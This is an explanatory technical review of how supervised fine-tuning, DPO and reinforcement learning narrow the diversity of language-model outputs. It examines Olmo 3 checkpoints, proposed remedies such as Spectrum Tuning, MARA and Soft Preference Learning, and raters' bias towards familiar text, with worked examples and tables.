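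The checkpoints come from three training lines that share a base model. The Think line uses SFT on worked solutions from two related models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then RL with verifiable rewards. The Instruct line has the same three stages but different data. Its SFT set has about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, drawn from a wider range of sources that includes GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The six RL-Zero models are trained without SFT or DPO. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance, averaged over the tasks.

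| Line | SFT | DPO | Final RL | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. Karouzos and colleagues also converted the embeddings into an effective number of different responses among the 16, which fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 overall and from 6.9 to 2.6 for stories. But the wording of the stories became more varied, and the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think line. Part of the overall drop occurred because wrong answers disappeared, and the size of that part depends on the task.

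The Think line lost most of its diversity in SFT, leaving little for DPO to remove, while the Instruct line lost a large further share in DPO. If the training method alone determined the narrowing, the two lines should have lost similar amounts at each stage. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data affects when and how sharply output narrows. It seems to have less effect on the final amount of diversity, since both lines finished with about a third of the base model's.

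The Instruct figure reflects two rounds of SFT, because that line's SFT began from the Think line's SFT model rather than the base model. The second round raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. On TruthfulQA, embedding distance fell from 0.353 to 0.119 after the Think line's SFT, then rose to 0.327 after the Instruct line's. So although SFT can reduce the diversity of a model's output, it can also increase it when the output is already narrow. It is unclear whether the base model's old answers returned or the new examples supplied different ones.

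This shared history also makes it hard to isolate the effect of using two teachers. The second data set had more sources, but it also had different tasks and no reasoning traces, and the model trained on it had already narrowed. The paper's figures show that the Instruct line lost more than the Think line during SFT on WildBench, a set of real user requests (61% against 52%), and on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions (51% against 45%), although the paper's text says the Think line lost more on all 15 tasks.

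RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence that SFT and DPO are to blame than it appears, because these models also changed much less. A model that still writes much like the base model will keep most of its diversity. On grade-school maths problems, the RL-Zero models' first attempts were right 50–61% of the time, about as often as the base model's and far less often than the final Think model's. A language model that judged pairs of stories chose RL-Zero's over the base model's only about half the time, but chose the final Think and Instruct models' stories more than 97% of the time. The exception was a longer-trained coding variant, which went from 1.6% to 66.5% on the first attempt at a set of programming problems with no drop in the overall distance between its programs, although its correct programs were more alike than the base model's few correct ones.

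Written reasoning might have caused the Think line's narrowing by leading every attempt to the same conclusion. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so that the Think models answered immediately. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, which holds for most of them. On the 12 tasks other than summarisation, the final Think model's distance averages 0.118 both with and without reasoning.

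On the three summarisation tasks, however, distance rose. It doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 for summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and roughly doubled on the two sets of news articles. But the summaries got much worse. On Reddit posts, the judge preferred the model's summary to the reference 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%, so much of the recovered variety may have come from bad summaries. The test supports the view that the narrowing is mostly in the weights and not in the act of reasoning, but the paper's claim that variety recovered nowhere is too strong.

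All these figures come from one model family at one size, sampled at a temperature of 0.6. The only check at a higher temperature used the base model, whose distance was 0.37 at its recommended settings and 0.32 at the matched ones. Nobody tested the tuned models at temperature 1.0, so the gap there could be larger or smaller.

### Keeping the choice of subject out of SFT

If narrow examples are the problem, a developer could try to teach a model how to write good responses without also teaching it to favour the examples' subjects. Springer and colleagues designed annotation-anchored training to do this. They divide the probability of a response into two parts:

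π(y | x) = Σ_z R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z).

Here z is the content of the response, such as its topic, characters and setting. R is the probability of choosing that content, and Q is the probability of the text given that content. Ordinary SFT changes both R and Q, while annotation-anchored training aims to change only Q.

The method starts in pretraining, where another language model labels each chunk of text with short tags for features such as topic, location and the people mentioned, and the new model learns to predict the tags and then the text. In SFT, each example has a prompt, tags and a response, but the tags don't count towards the loss, so training puts almost no direct pressure on the model to change how it chooses them. The finished model writes a set of tags and then a response that fits them. In one sample, a model trained with ordinary SFT wrote a story about a girl called Alice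 with a heart as vast as the ocean, while the model trained with tags first wrote tags for Baghdad and a person called Mir Hussein.

Springer and colleagues also measured the average entropy of the story attributes in the models they trained themselves, as they did when comparing released models.

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
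| Annotation-anchored | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored, answering without tags | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary SFT and the base model at the largest size, 56% at the middle size and 73% at the smallest. Average accuracy on general benchmarks hardly changed (62.3% against 62.4% at the largest size), so the extra variety didn't come from a failure to learn from SFT.

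The last row of the table is the most informative about whether content was lost. Entropy fell back to about the level of ordinary SFT when the tags were left out, even though the weights were the same. At least in this model, the wider range of stories was still available but had become improbable without the right kind of prompt, which fits crowding out better than erasure.

Adding tags only in SFT worked much less well. At 1 billion parameters it raised entropy from 6.64 to 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method, so a developer can't easily apply the method to an existing base model. The largest model tested had 2.5 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial assistant. The same outside model supplied the training tags and labelled the stories for the entropy measure, which might favour a method that varies the kinds of features that the outside model labels.

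### Training on many valid outputs

Another approach leaves pretraining unchanged and changes the fine-tuning data. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, all with many acceptable outputs. The outputs include individual people's survey answers, poems in a given form and draws from random distributions. Each training sequence describes a task and then lists many outputs for it in random order. The model trains on the data once, with the usual cross-entropy loss computed only on the outputs.

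When the model predicts the first output, it can use only the description. Any single guess will usually be wrong, so the model keeps its loss low by spreading probability over the whole range of likely outputs. Later in the list, it can also use the earlier outputs to adjust that range.

Sorensen and colleagues measured something very close to coverage. They wrote 22 tasks whose answers a program could check, sampled 100 responses to each at temperature 1, and counted the distinct valid ones. The averages below are for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

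| Model | Description only | Three examples | Description and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Developer's instruct model | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

The base models did badly when given only a description because fewer than 20% of their responses were valid. With examples, they produced about twice as many distinct valid answers as the instruct models. Spectrum Tuning gave the models much of the instruct models' ability to follow a description without the same loss of coverage. On seven other data sets, the Spectrum-tuned models' output probabilities were closer to the true or human distributions than the instruct models' were, and slightly closer on average than the base models'.

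Two further experiments help separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. In the first, which used the same method and 3,900 training sequences in each case, a model trained on tasks with a single right answer produced 12.7 distinct valid responses from a description, while one trained on the varied tasks produced 21.8. In the second, Sorensen and colleagues used the full data set but counted the loss only on the first output in each sequence, which is close to ordinary SFT with one response per prompt. That model produced 37.9 distinct valid responses, slightly more than with the full method, but did worse when it had examples to learn from. Training on one response per prompt evidently doesn't have to narrow output, provided the responses vary across the data set and the model doesn't train on them repeatedly.

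When training started from the developers' instruct models instead of the base models, the resulting models gave 33.4 distinct valid answers, nearly as many as the 36.7 above. About 39,000 training sequences were therefore enough to undo much of the narrowing, which suggests that the instruct models had not permanently lost most of the missing answers.

However, Spectrum Tuning doesn't produce a good general assistant. The tuned models did worse than the instruct models on standard capability tests and often ignored requirements such as answering in five words. People also judged one model family's answers to two sets of open-ended chat prompts. On one set of 100 prompts, the Spectrum-tuned model gave more distinct usable answers than the base and instruct models. On the other set, it did about as well as the base model.

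### Fine-tuning towards a known distribution

It is hard to say whether a model's stories are too similar without knowing how varied they ought to be. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, avoided that problem by fine-tuning on data from a known population, such as answers to opinion surveys. They measured diversity by the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match:

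C(p) = Σᵢ pᵢ².

In the fable example, this chance is 27% for the base model and 73% after the five training steps. The ratio R is the model's figure divided by the target's, and it equals 1 when the model repeats itself as often as the population does. If the base model were the target, R would be about 2.8 after those five steps. A value below 1 means the model is more varied than it should be.

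Imagine fitting the same model many times on different samples of the data. Let q be the fitted distribution, p the target, and b the difference between the average q and p. The expected value of Σqᵢ² is the sum of the squared averages plus the variance. Substituting p + b for the average and expanding gives

E[R] = 1 + (variance + Σbᵢ² + 2Σpᵢbᵢ) / C(p).

The variance and the squared bias can only raise R. For example, suppose the true split between two answers is 50–50, and small samples lead the model to learn 60–40 half the time and 40–60 the other half. The average is right, but each fitted model repeats itself 52% of the time instead of 50%. The last term can have either sign. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to the common answers, and can then outweigh the other two. A small SFT set can therefore leave a model too narrow or too varied, depending on where the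 model started.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that |C(p) − C(q)| can't exceed the square root of KL(p ‖ q), which measures how much worse the model predicts the target's outputs than a perfect model would. The diversity gap must therefore eventually close as SFT brings the model closer to the target. But the guarantee is weak when there are many valid answers. If two random draws from the target match 5% of the time and the KL divergence is 0.01, two draws from the model could still match 15% of the time, three times as often as draws from the target.

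In the survey experiment, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruct models on answers to two US surveys and the World Values Survey. Each prompt gave a demographic group, a question and the possible answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, meaning their answers were far more uniform than those of the people they were imitating. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Smaller data sets sometimes moved a model further from that level. Qwen3.5-2B began closest to it, but early fine-tuning pushed its ratio up to 2.22 on one of the US surveys before it fell again.

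The other test used human solutions to programming problems and compared the structure of the programs. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models produced too much variety and the two Gemma models too little, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved all four ratios towards 1.

A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that a model covers the right answers. If a population splits 70–30 and a model splits 30–70, two random answers from the population are as likely to match as two from the model. A survey question also has only a few listed options, while a request for a story has a practically unlimited number of possible answers, and no one has a representative sample of the stories a model ought to tell.

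Differences in the training data explain why these results differ from Springer and colleagues' finding that more SFT examples made stories less varied. Survey data contain the disagreements of thousands of people, so fitting them more closely made the models more varied. The instruction data in the story experiments contained a narrower range of stories than pretraining had, so fitting them more closely reduced variety.

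## How optimising a reward concentrates probability

Reinforcement learning can narrow output even when two good responses have almost the same score. The amount of narrowing depends mainly on how large the reward gaps are relative to β, the weight of the KL penalty.

### The optimum of the penalised objective

Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability for a response y, and r(y) its reward. RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the probabilities π that maximise

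J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Taking out a factor of −β merges the two sums:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The expression π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) doesn't add up to 1 over all responses, but dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a set of probabilities:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective is then β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only maximum. In effect, training pushes the model toward π\*, the distribution obtained by multiplying each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

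Z cancels when we compare two responses, a and b:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

A reward gap of 0.1 therefore multiplies the ratio by e², or about 7, at β = 0.05 and by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, at β = 0.01. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of β for RLHF and DPO. The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

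Suppose the reward model scores The Tortoise and the Hare 0.1 higher than each of the other four fables in the earlier example, perhaps because raters slightly prefer it, and that training reaches the optimum.

| β | Multiplier for the Tortoise | Probability of the Tortoise | Probability of the Lion | Distinct fables expected in ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 4.0 |
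| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.64 | 0.047 | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.83 | 0.022 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 0.9999 | 0.000009 | 1.0 |

Optimising a reward can concentrate probability on an answer that was not the most common at the start. If The Lion and the Mouse had the extra 0.1 of reward instead, it would become as likely as the Tortoise at β = 0.1 / log 5, or about 0.06, and would dominate at much smaller values.

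Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested the role of β by training models towards one side of everyday value conflicts, such as individual choice versus the group's wishes. The favoured side became more dominant with more training or a weaker penalty. After the same number of steps, models with a weaker penalty were also worse at taking the other side when told to. The experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect, but because the training data were deliberately one-sided, it can't show how large the effect is in ordinary assistants.

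### Equal rewards and the filtered model

When a program marks answers right or wrong, every right answer has the same reward, so the exponential factors cancel and any two right answers keep the probability ratio they had in the starting model. The Tortoise stays five times as probable as the Lion at any β above zero. Since the starting model has usually been through SFT, the target also preserves any narrowing that SFT caused.

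Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out this case in full. Here β controls only the share of answers that are right, and its effect depends on the starting model. For 90% of answers to be right at the optimum, β must be about 0.23 if the starting model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. As β approaches zero, the target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up.

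Filtering can increase coverage. If half of a model's replies weren't fables and the other half followed the proportions above, ten replies would include about 3.0 distinct fables on average. Drawing all ten from the fables alone would raise that to 4.0. So with equal rewards, the penalised optimum is no narrower over the right answers than the starting model. If reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards makes the right answers more alike, something other than this optimum must be the cause.

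### A target that is already concentrated

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue that even a perfect optimiser would produce concentrated output, because the usual objective defines a concentrated target distribution. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks under either direction of the KL penalty, so the shape of the target matters more than the direction. The direction was commonly blamed because KL(π ‖ π₀), which RLHF normally uses, is reputed to settle on one peak of a distribution, while KL(π₀ ‖ π) is reputed to cover all the peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition comes from models too simple to fit the target. Switching the order of the penalty produces a different target, which can be just as concentrated.

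GX-Chen and colleagues base their case on the two results above. When rewards differ and β is small, a small reward gap greatly changes the ratio between two answers' probabilities. At β = 0.001, which they treat as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 multiplies that ratio by more than 10⁴³. When rewards are equal, good answers that were rare in the starting model stay rare. The first result strongly supports the view that the objective causes narrowing. The second shows only that the objective doesn't correct an imbalance in the starting model, and "designed to mode collapse" seems too strong a description of that.

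In their simplest experiment with a language model, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, mostly 1, which the starting model already favoured. Because the rewards were equal, the optimum would have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Any run that settled on 2 had moved even further from that optimum. Something in the training process must therefore have added to the narrowing.

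GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the target itself is spread out. In each batch, it picks out the responses whose reward reaches a threshold and takes as its anchor, z, the one that the starting model finds most probable. Each good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β log(π₀(z) / π₀(y)).

Putting this into the formula for π\* cancels π₀(y), so every good response gets the same target probability. If all five fables are equally good and β is 0.05, the Lion's bonus is 0.05 × log 5, or about 0.08. Each fable's target probability becomes 20%, so ten draws would include about 4.5 different fables on average, compared with 4.0 for the starting model.

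In the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs learned the required format and still produced the two answers almost equally often. The results for open-ended chat are weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and counted how many functionally different answers it gave to each test prompt. The untrained model averaged 4.01, and models trained with two standard algorithms averaged 3.96 and 3.88, so there was hardly any collapse on this measure. MARA averaged 4.14 with the usual penalty and 4.62 with the reversed one, with standard errors of about 0.25. Both MARA versions scored lower than the untrained model on embedding distance.

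MARA also equalises probability across whole responses rather than across items. If the model can tell the Tortoise story in a thousand acceptable ways and the Lion story in only ten, equal probability for every telling would still give the Tortoise 99% of the total.

### Feedback during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look for the cause in how probabilities change during training. They consider a model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes, each with its own adjustable score zᵢ and a probability pᵢ given by softmax. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, r̄, the scores change at the rate

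dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄).

The bracket measures how much better than average the outcome is. The factor pᵢ appears because outcomes the model produces more often receive more of the updates. Of two equally good outcomes, the more common one gains more probability, which increases its share of later updates.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal, and that entropy bonuses and KL penalties only oppose it. This conclusion needs some qualification, because if every outcome has the same reward, the bracket is zero and the probabilities don't change. The feedback occurs only when there are worse outcomes to take probability from.

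Suppose a model gives one right answer 40% of the time, another right answer 20% of the time and a single wrong answer 40% of the time, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Solving the equation shows that the ratio of the first right answer's probability to the second's rises from 2 to about 3.2 by the time the model is 90% accurate, and to about 8 at 99%. The ratio then keeps growing, but more and more slowly, because there are hardly any errors left to learn from. The process therefore narrows output even though both right answers earn the same reward, but most of the narrowing comes late, when accuracy is already high.

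A KL penalty changes the final result of this process. For any β above zero, the only optimum keeps the starting ratio between equally rewarded answers, so the penalty should eventually pull the two right answers back towards 2 to 1. When β is small, that pull is weak, and training may stop long before it takes effect. Dymetman found something similar in a toy model that could represent the filtered model exactly. Even with exact gradients, training from the starting model collapsed when β was small, because the early push towards valid answers was so steep. The same thing may have happened in the 1-or-2 runs.

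To fix this, Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its share of the current group of samples. If 12 of 16 responses give the Tortoise and four give the Lion, each Tortoise receives 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each Lion receives 1/0.25, or 4. Both fables then receive 16 in total, so the more common one no longer has an advantage. In the idealised model, training then makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. Rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would lead to a split of about 53 to 47, whereas under the ordinary penalised objective at β = 0.01, an even start would end at 22,000 to 1 in favour of the first outcome.

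The tests used HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with a known list of valid solutions, so the results measure coverage directly. They compared the method with GRPO, a standard group-based algorithm, on Gemma-3 4B Instruct.

| Puzzle | Valid solutions found, GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

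These are large gains, but Sinha and colleagues don't report the untrained model's coverage, so it isn't clear how much coverage GRPO had removed. The method is also sensitive to its settings. On the causal puzzles, the 43.9% came from the best of 15 combinations of group size and a cap on the scaling, and with groups of four the figure was only 17.6%. The method also requires a program that can recognise when two outputs are the same outcome, which is easy for a small graph but hard for a story.

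### Where DPO sends the freed probability

DPO has the same theoretical optimum as RLHF. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, it minimises

−log σ(β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)]),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls whenever the gap between the two terms widens. Raising the preferred response does that, but so does lowering the rejected one, even if the preferred one also becomes less likely.

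Lowering the probability of the rejected response is often the easier way to widen the log-probability gap between it and the preferred response. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes this to the logarithm, which is steeper at low probabilities. Cutting a rejected response from 0.02 to 0.01 widens the gap as much as doubling a preferred one from 0.2 to 0.4, although it changes the probability by only a twentieth as much. The rejected term can therefore dominate training.

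The loss doesn't specify where the freed probability should go. If training pushed The Boy Who Cried Wolf from 0.25 to almost zero and left the other fables' scores alone, softmax would share out the 0.25 in proportion to what each already had, making them all more likely. The Tortoise would take more than half of it, rising from 0.40 to 0.53, while the Lion would rise only from 0.08 to 0.11. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a general theorem along these lines, showing that the probability can move to whichever response was already the most likely, even if that response isn't in the pair.

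In real networks, DPO often makes the preferred response less probable, a result known as likelihood displacement. This can happen because responses share weights. If every response had its own separate score, a DPO step on one pair could only make the preferred response more probable. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected responses in test data fell after DPO.

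*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reproduced the effect in a very simple setting. Each of three models trained on a single prompt with two one-word answers, such as "Yes" and "Sure" or "No" and "Never". The preferred word's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every run. When the two words had similar meanings, the lost probability often went to words with the opposite meaning.

Shared meaning between responses could explain this. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a single pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one, with a negligible effect on unrelated ones. Across a large data set, one pair may lower the probability of responses that another pair raises.

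These experiments measured individual responses, not coverage, and their implications for coverage are mixed. *Rethinking DPO* found that probability moved towards responses outside the training data, which could make output more varied or fill it with poor answers. If probability instead moves to the response that was already most common, output becomes less varied. This may partly explain why DPO removed much more diversity from one Olmo 3 line than from the other, though nobody has traced where the probability went in those models.

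### Separating variety from closeness to the starting model

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty itself. It seems odd to blame the one term that holds the model back from its highest-reward answer, but their complaint is that a single weight has two jobs. The penalty splits exactly into

β KL(π ‖ π₀) = β × cross-entropy(π, π₀) − β × entropy(π).

The cross-entropy is high when the tuned model writes text to which the starting model assigns low probability, so penalising it keeps the text fluent. The entropy term rewards variety. Because β scales both terms, a developer who lowers it to let the model learn more from the reward also weakens the incentive for variety.

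When raters disagree, optimising a reward can nearly eliminate the answer that the minority prefers. The standard reward model turns a preference share p into a reward gap of log(p / (1 − p)), so if 80% of raters prefer one answer to another, the gap is log 4. Optimising that reward with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the original odds between the two answers by 4 to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, two answers that started equally likely end up at 4¹⁰ to 1, so the majority's choice appears 99.9999% of the time. A mild preference for one synonym over another would be amplified in the same way.

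Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, α. The optimum becomes

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α).

Setting α equal to β restores the standard method. At α = 1, the 80–20 split among raters gives odds of 4 to 1 in the output, again assuming that the starting model gives both options equal probability. But π₀ also has less influence. If β stays at 0.1 when α rises to 1, text that was a million times less likely than some alternative under the starting model becomes only about four times less likely, given equal rewards. That may be one reason why quality falls at high values of α. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that a lower α, which favours the majority, would remove noise if much of the disagreement among raters, who differed on 37% of the pairs in the training data, was random error. They got the best results with α between β and 1.

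The method has a DPO-style loss, so it doesn't require reinforcement learning. In theory, it acts like a temperature of α/β applied to whole responses, which flattens their probabilities without changing their ranking. Ordinary temperature acts on each token separately, and one bad token can ruin the rest of the response.

In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a DPO model was asked twice for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, and it wrote about a Dr. Amelia both times. At a temperature of 1.4 the names varied more, but one story broke down into fragments of code. A Soft Preference Learning model with α/β = 2 produced two different doctors and mostly coherent text. On general chat prompts, each measure of diversity was paired with a measure of quality, giving nine pairings. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine,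 and on six of them it beat every sampling method tested.

The extra variety helped with mathematics only when problems were hard and the model had many attempts. On the hardest grade-school problems, the more varied model needed 84 attempts to match the success rate DPO reached with 128. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best.

### Why a nonzero probability is not coverage

The factor exp(reward/β) is always positive, so the penalised optimum gives some probability to every response that the starting model could produce. This could be taken to mean that the penalty rules out collapse. For example, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) presents a KL penalty together with an entropy bonus as a way to avoid mode collapse when training a model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps.

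Mathematically, the objective never requires a model to erase anything completely, but coverage depends on a limited number of samples. In the table above, the Lion's probability at β = 0.01 is about nine in a million. A user would need about 76,000 draws for an even chance of seeing it once, so in practice the model has stopped telling that fable. At β = 0.1, the Lion still has a 38% chance of appearing in ten draws, down from 57%. The penalty protects coverage when β is large compared with the reward gaps.

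The objection also assumes that training reaches the optimum. Dymetman gives a small example in which it can't. The model writes three-digit sequences using only the digits 0, 1 and 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last digits match. Nine of the 27 sequences are valid. Each digit the model chooses depends only on the one before it, so the model can't directly make the last digit match the first, but it can repeat the same digit three times. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the other six valid sequences, which had almost no probability under the trained model.

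Dymetman points out that the same simple model could have come much closer to the filtered model. The total variation distance between them (half the summed absolute difference in probabilities, from 0 to 1) was about 0.67 after training with small β, but could have been about 0.37. However, the versions with better coverage produced invalid sequences much more often. One of them gave valid sequences only 39% of the time, hardly better than the untrained model's 35%. A language model is less limited than this toy model because it can look back at all the earlier text. How often its limits force a choice between coverage and validity is an open question.

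### Why reinforcement learning narrowed Olmo 3's base model so little

Olmo 3's RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, which is puzzling if optimising a reward concentrates probability. The recipe that Karouzos and colleagues describe for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning doesn't even have a KL penalty. Without one, the formula for π\* no longer applies. With right-or-wrong rewards, a model that always gives the same right answer then scores as well as one that gives many different right answers, so the objective didn't protect diversity but also didn't penalise it among right answers.

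Part of the explanation may be that most of these models hardly became more accurate. In the idealised account of Sinha and colleagues, common right answers become more likely relative to rare ones only while the model is moving probability away from wrong answers, so a model whose accuracy barely changes should narrow very little. The longer-trained coding variant fits this account, since it improved a great deal and its correct programs became more alike.

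Reinforcement learning also tends to keep a model close to its starting point. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, this holds to some extent even without a penalty for moving away from it, because the model learns from its own samples. SFT on another model's solutions can move it much further. The choice of tasks probably affected the diversity figure too. Three of the four main RL-Zero variants trained on maths, code or precise instructions, while the figure is an average that also covers stories and news summaries. Rewarding correct arithmetic doesn't directly push a model to favour one kind of story.

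None of this shows that reinforcement learning on a base model preserves coverage. A fairer test would continue RL-Zero training until the models were as accurate as Olmo 3 Think, then compare how varied their correct answers are. Adding a reward model trained on human preferences would also help, because it would reward some acceptable answers more than others, whereas a program that only checks correctness rewards all correct answers equally.

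## Raters' preference for familiar text

A reward concentrates output most when it scores equally good answers differently. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace these differences to the people who compare responses. They argue that raters tend to pick text that feels familiar over equally good alternatives, a tendency they call typicality bias, and that the reward model learns it. Skobelev and colleagues note that collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove this bias, because a reward model that captured raters' preferences perfectly would capture this one too.

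The preference is probably real. The evidence that it causes much of the narrowing is a good deal weaker.

### Mere exposure and ease of processing

The idea comes from psychology, where the best-known finding behind it is the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things more just by encountering them repeatedly. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) first asked 100 students which word in each of 154 pairs of opposites, such as "better" and "worse", had the more favourable meaning. In 126 pairs, the word most students chose was the more common one in print. That doesn't show that exposure causes liking, because people may write more often about things they like.

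To test whether familiarity causes liking or the reverse, Zajonc told 72 people that they were learning to pronounce a foreign language and showed them nonsense words up to 25 times each, for about two seconds at a time. They then guessed whether each word meant something good or bad. The words shown most often varied from person to person, so a word's pleasant sound couldn't produce the result by itself. All twelve words got better ratings from the people who had seen them more. The effect also appeared for all but one of a set of Chinese-like characters, which people looked at without trying to pronounce. Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to five raised ratings about as much as going from five to 25.

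A common explanation is processing fluency, the idea that people like what they find easy to take in. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman review several of their own experiments in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (2004). In one, people saw slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects. Just before each picture, an outline flashed by too quickly to notice. When the outline matched the picture, people recognised the object faster and liked the picture more. In another experiment, easily processed images increased activity in the smiling muscles within three seconds, before people gave any rating.

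These experiments are very different from comparing two chatbot answers. Most used pictures, symbols or single words. The effects also seem weaker when people know what they are reacting to. *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect* (Bornstein and D'Agostino, 1992) cites a meta-analysis in which exposure had a substantially larger effect when people weren't aware of having seen the stimulus. Raters read responses consciously, usually with instructions about what to look for.

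Familiarity can also put people off. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rises with exposure and then falls. A joke that everyone has heard may well get worse with more familiarity. Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, cite separate research in which people prefer things that are hard to process.

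Among other studies, Zhang and colleagues cite *Schema Congruity as a Basis for Product Evaluation* (Meyers-Levy and Tybout, 1989) for the idea that people accept information more readily when it fits what they already believe, but it doesn't really support them. In its three experiments with new products, the results were consistent with people rating products highest when they departed moderately from their category, rather than when they fitted it. So psychology makes a bias towards familiar text plausible, but we can't tell from it how large the bias is, and for very familiar content the bias might even be reversed.

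### How a mild preference becomes a strong one

Zhang and colleagues measure the familiarity of a response by its probability under a base model. They then model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_base(y),

where r_true is the response's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. (They add a noise term that depends only on the prompt, which makes no difference to the result.) If the base model is also the starting model for RLHF, putting this reward into the optimum from the previous section gives

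π\*(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β).

When several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises their base probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them to add up to 1.

Suppose the five fables are equally good, α is 0.1 and β is 0.05, so the power is 3. The raters' bias is very mild in this case. The Tortoise is five times as probable as the Lion under the base model, so its reward is higher by 0.1 × log 5, or about 0.16. Under the standard reward model, these raters would choose the Tortoise over the Lion only about 54% of the time.

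| Fable | Base probability | Probability after training | Chance of appearing in ten draws, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Tortoise and the Hare | 0.40 | 0.751 | 99% | over 99% |
| The Boy Who Cried Wolf | 0.25 | 0.183 | 94% | 87% |
| The Fox and the Grapes | 0.15 | 0.040 | 80% | 33% |
| The Ant and the Grasshopper | 0.12 | 0.020 | 72% | 19% |
| The Lion and the Mouse | 0.08 | 0.006 | 57% | 6% |

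Ten draws now yield about 2.4 different fables on average, down from 4.0.

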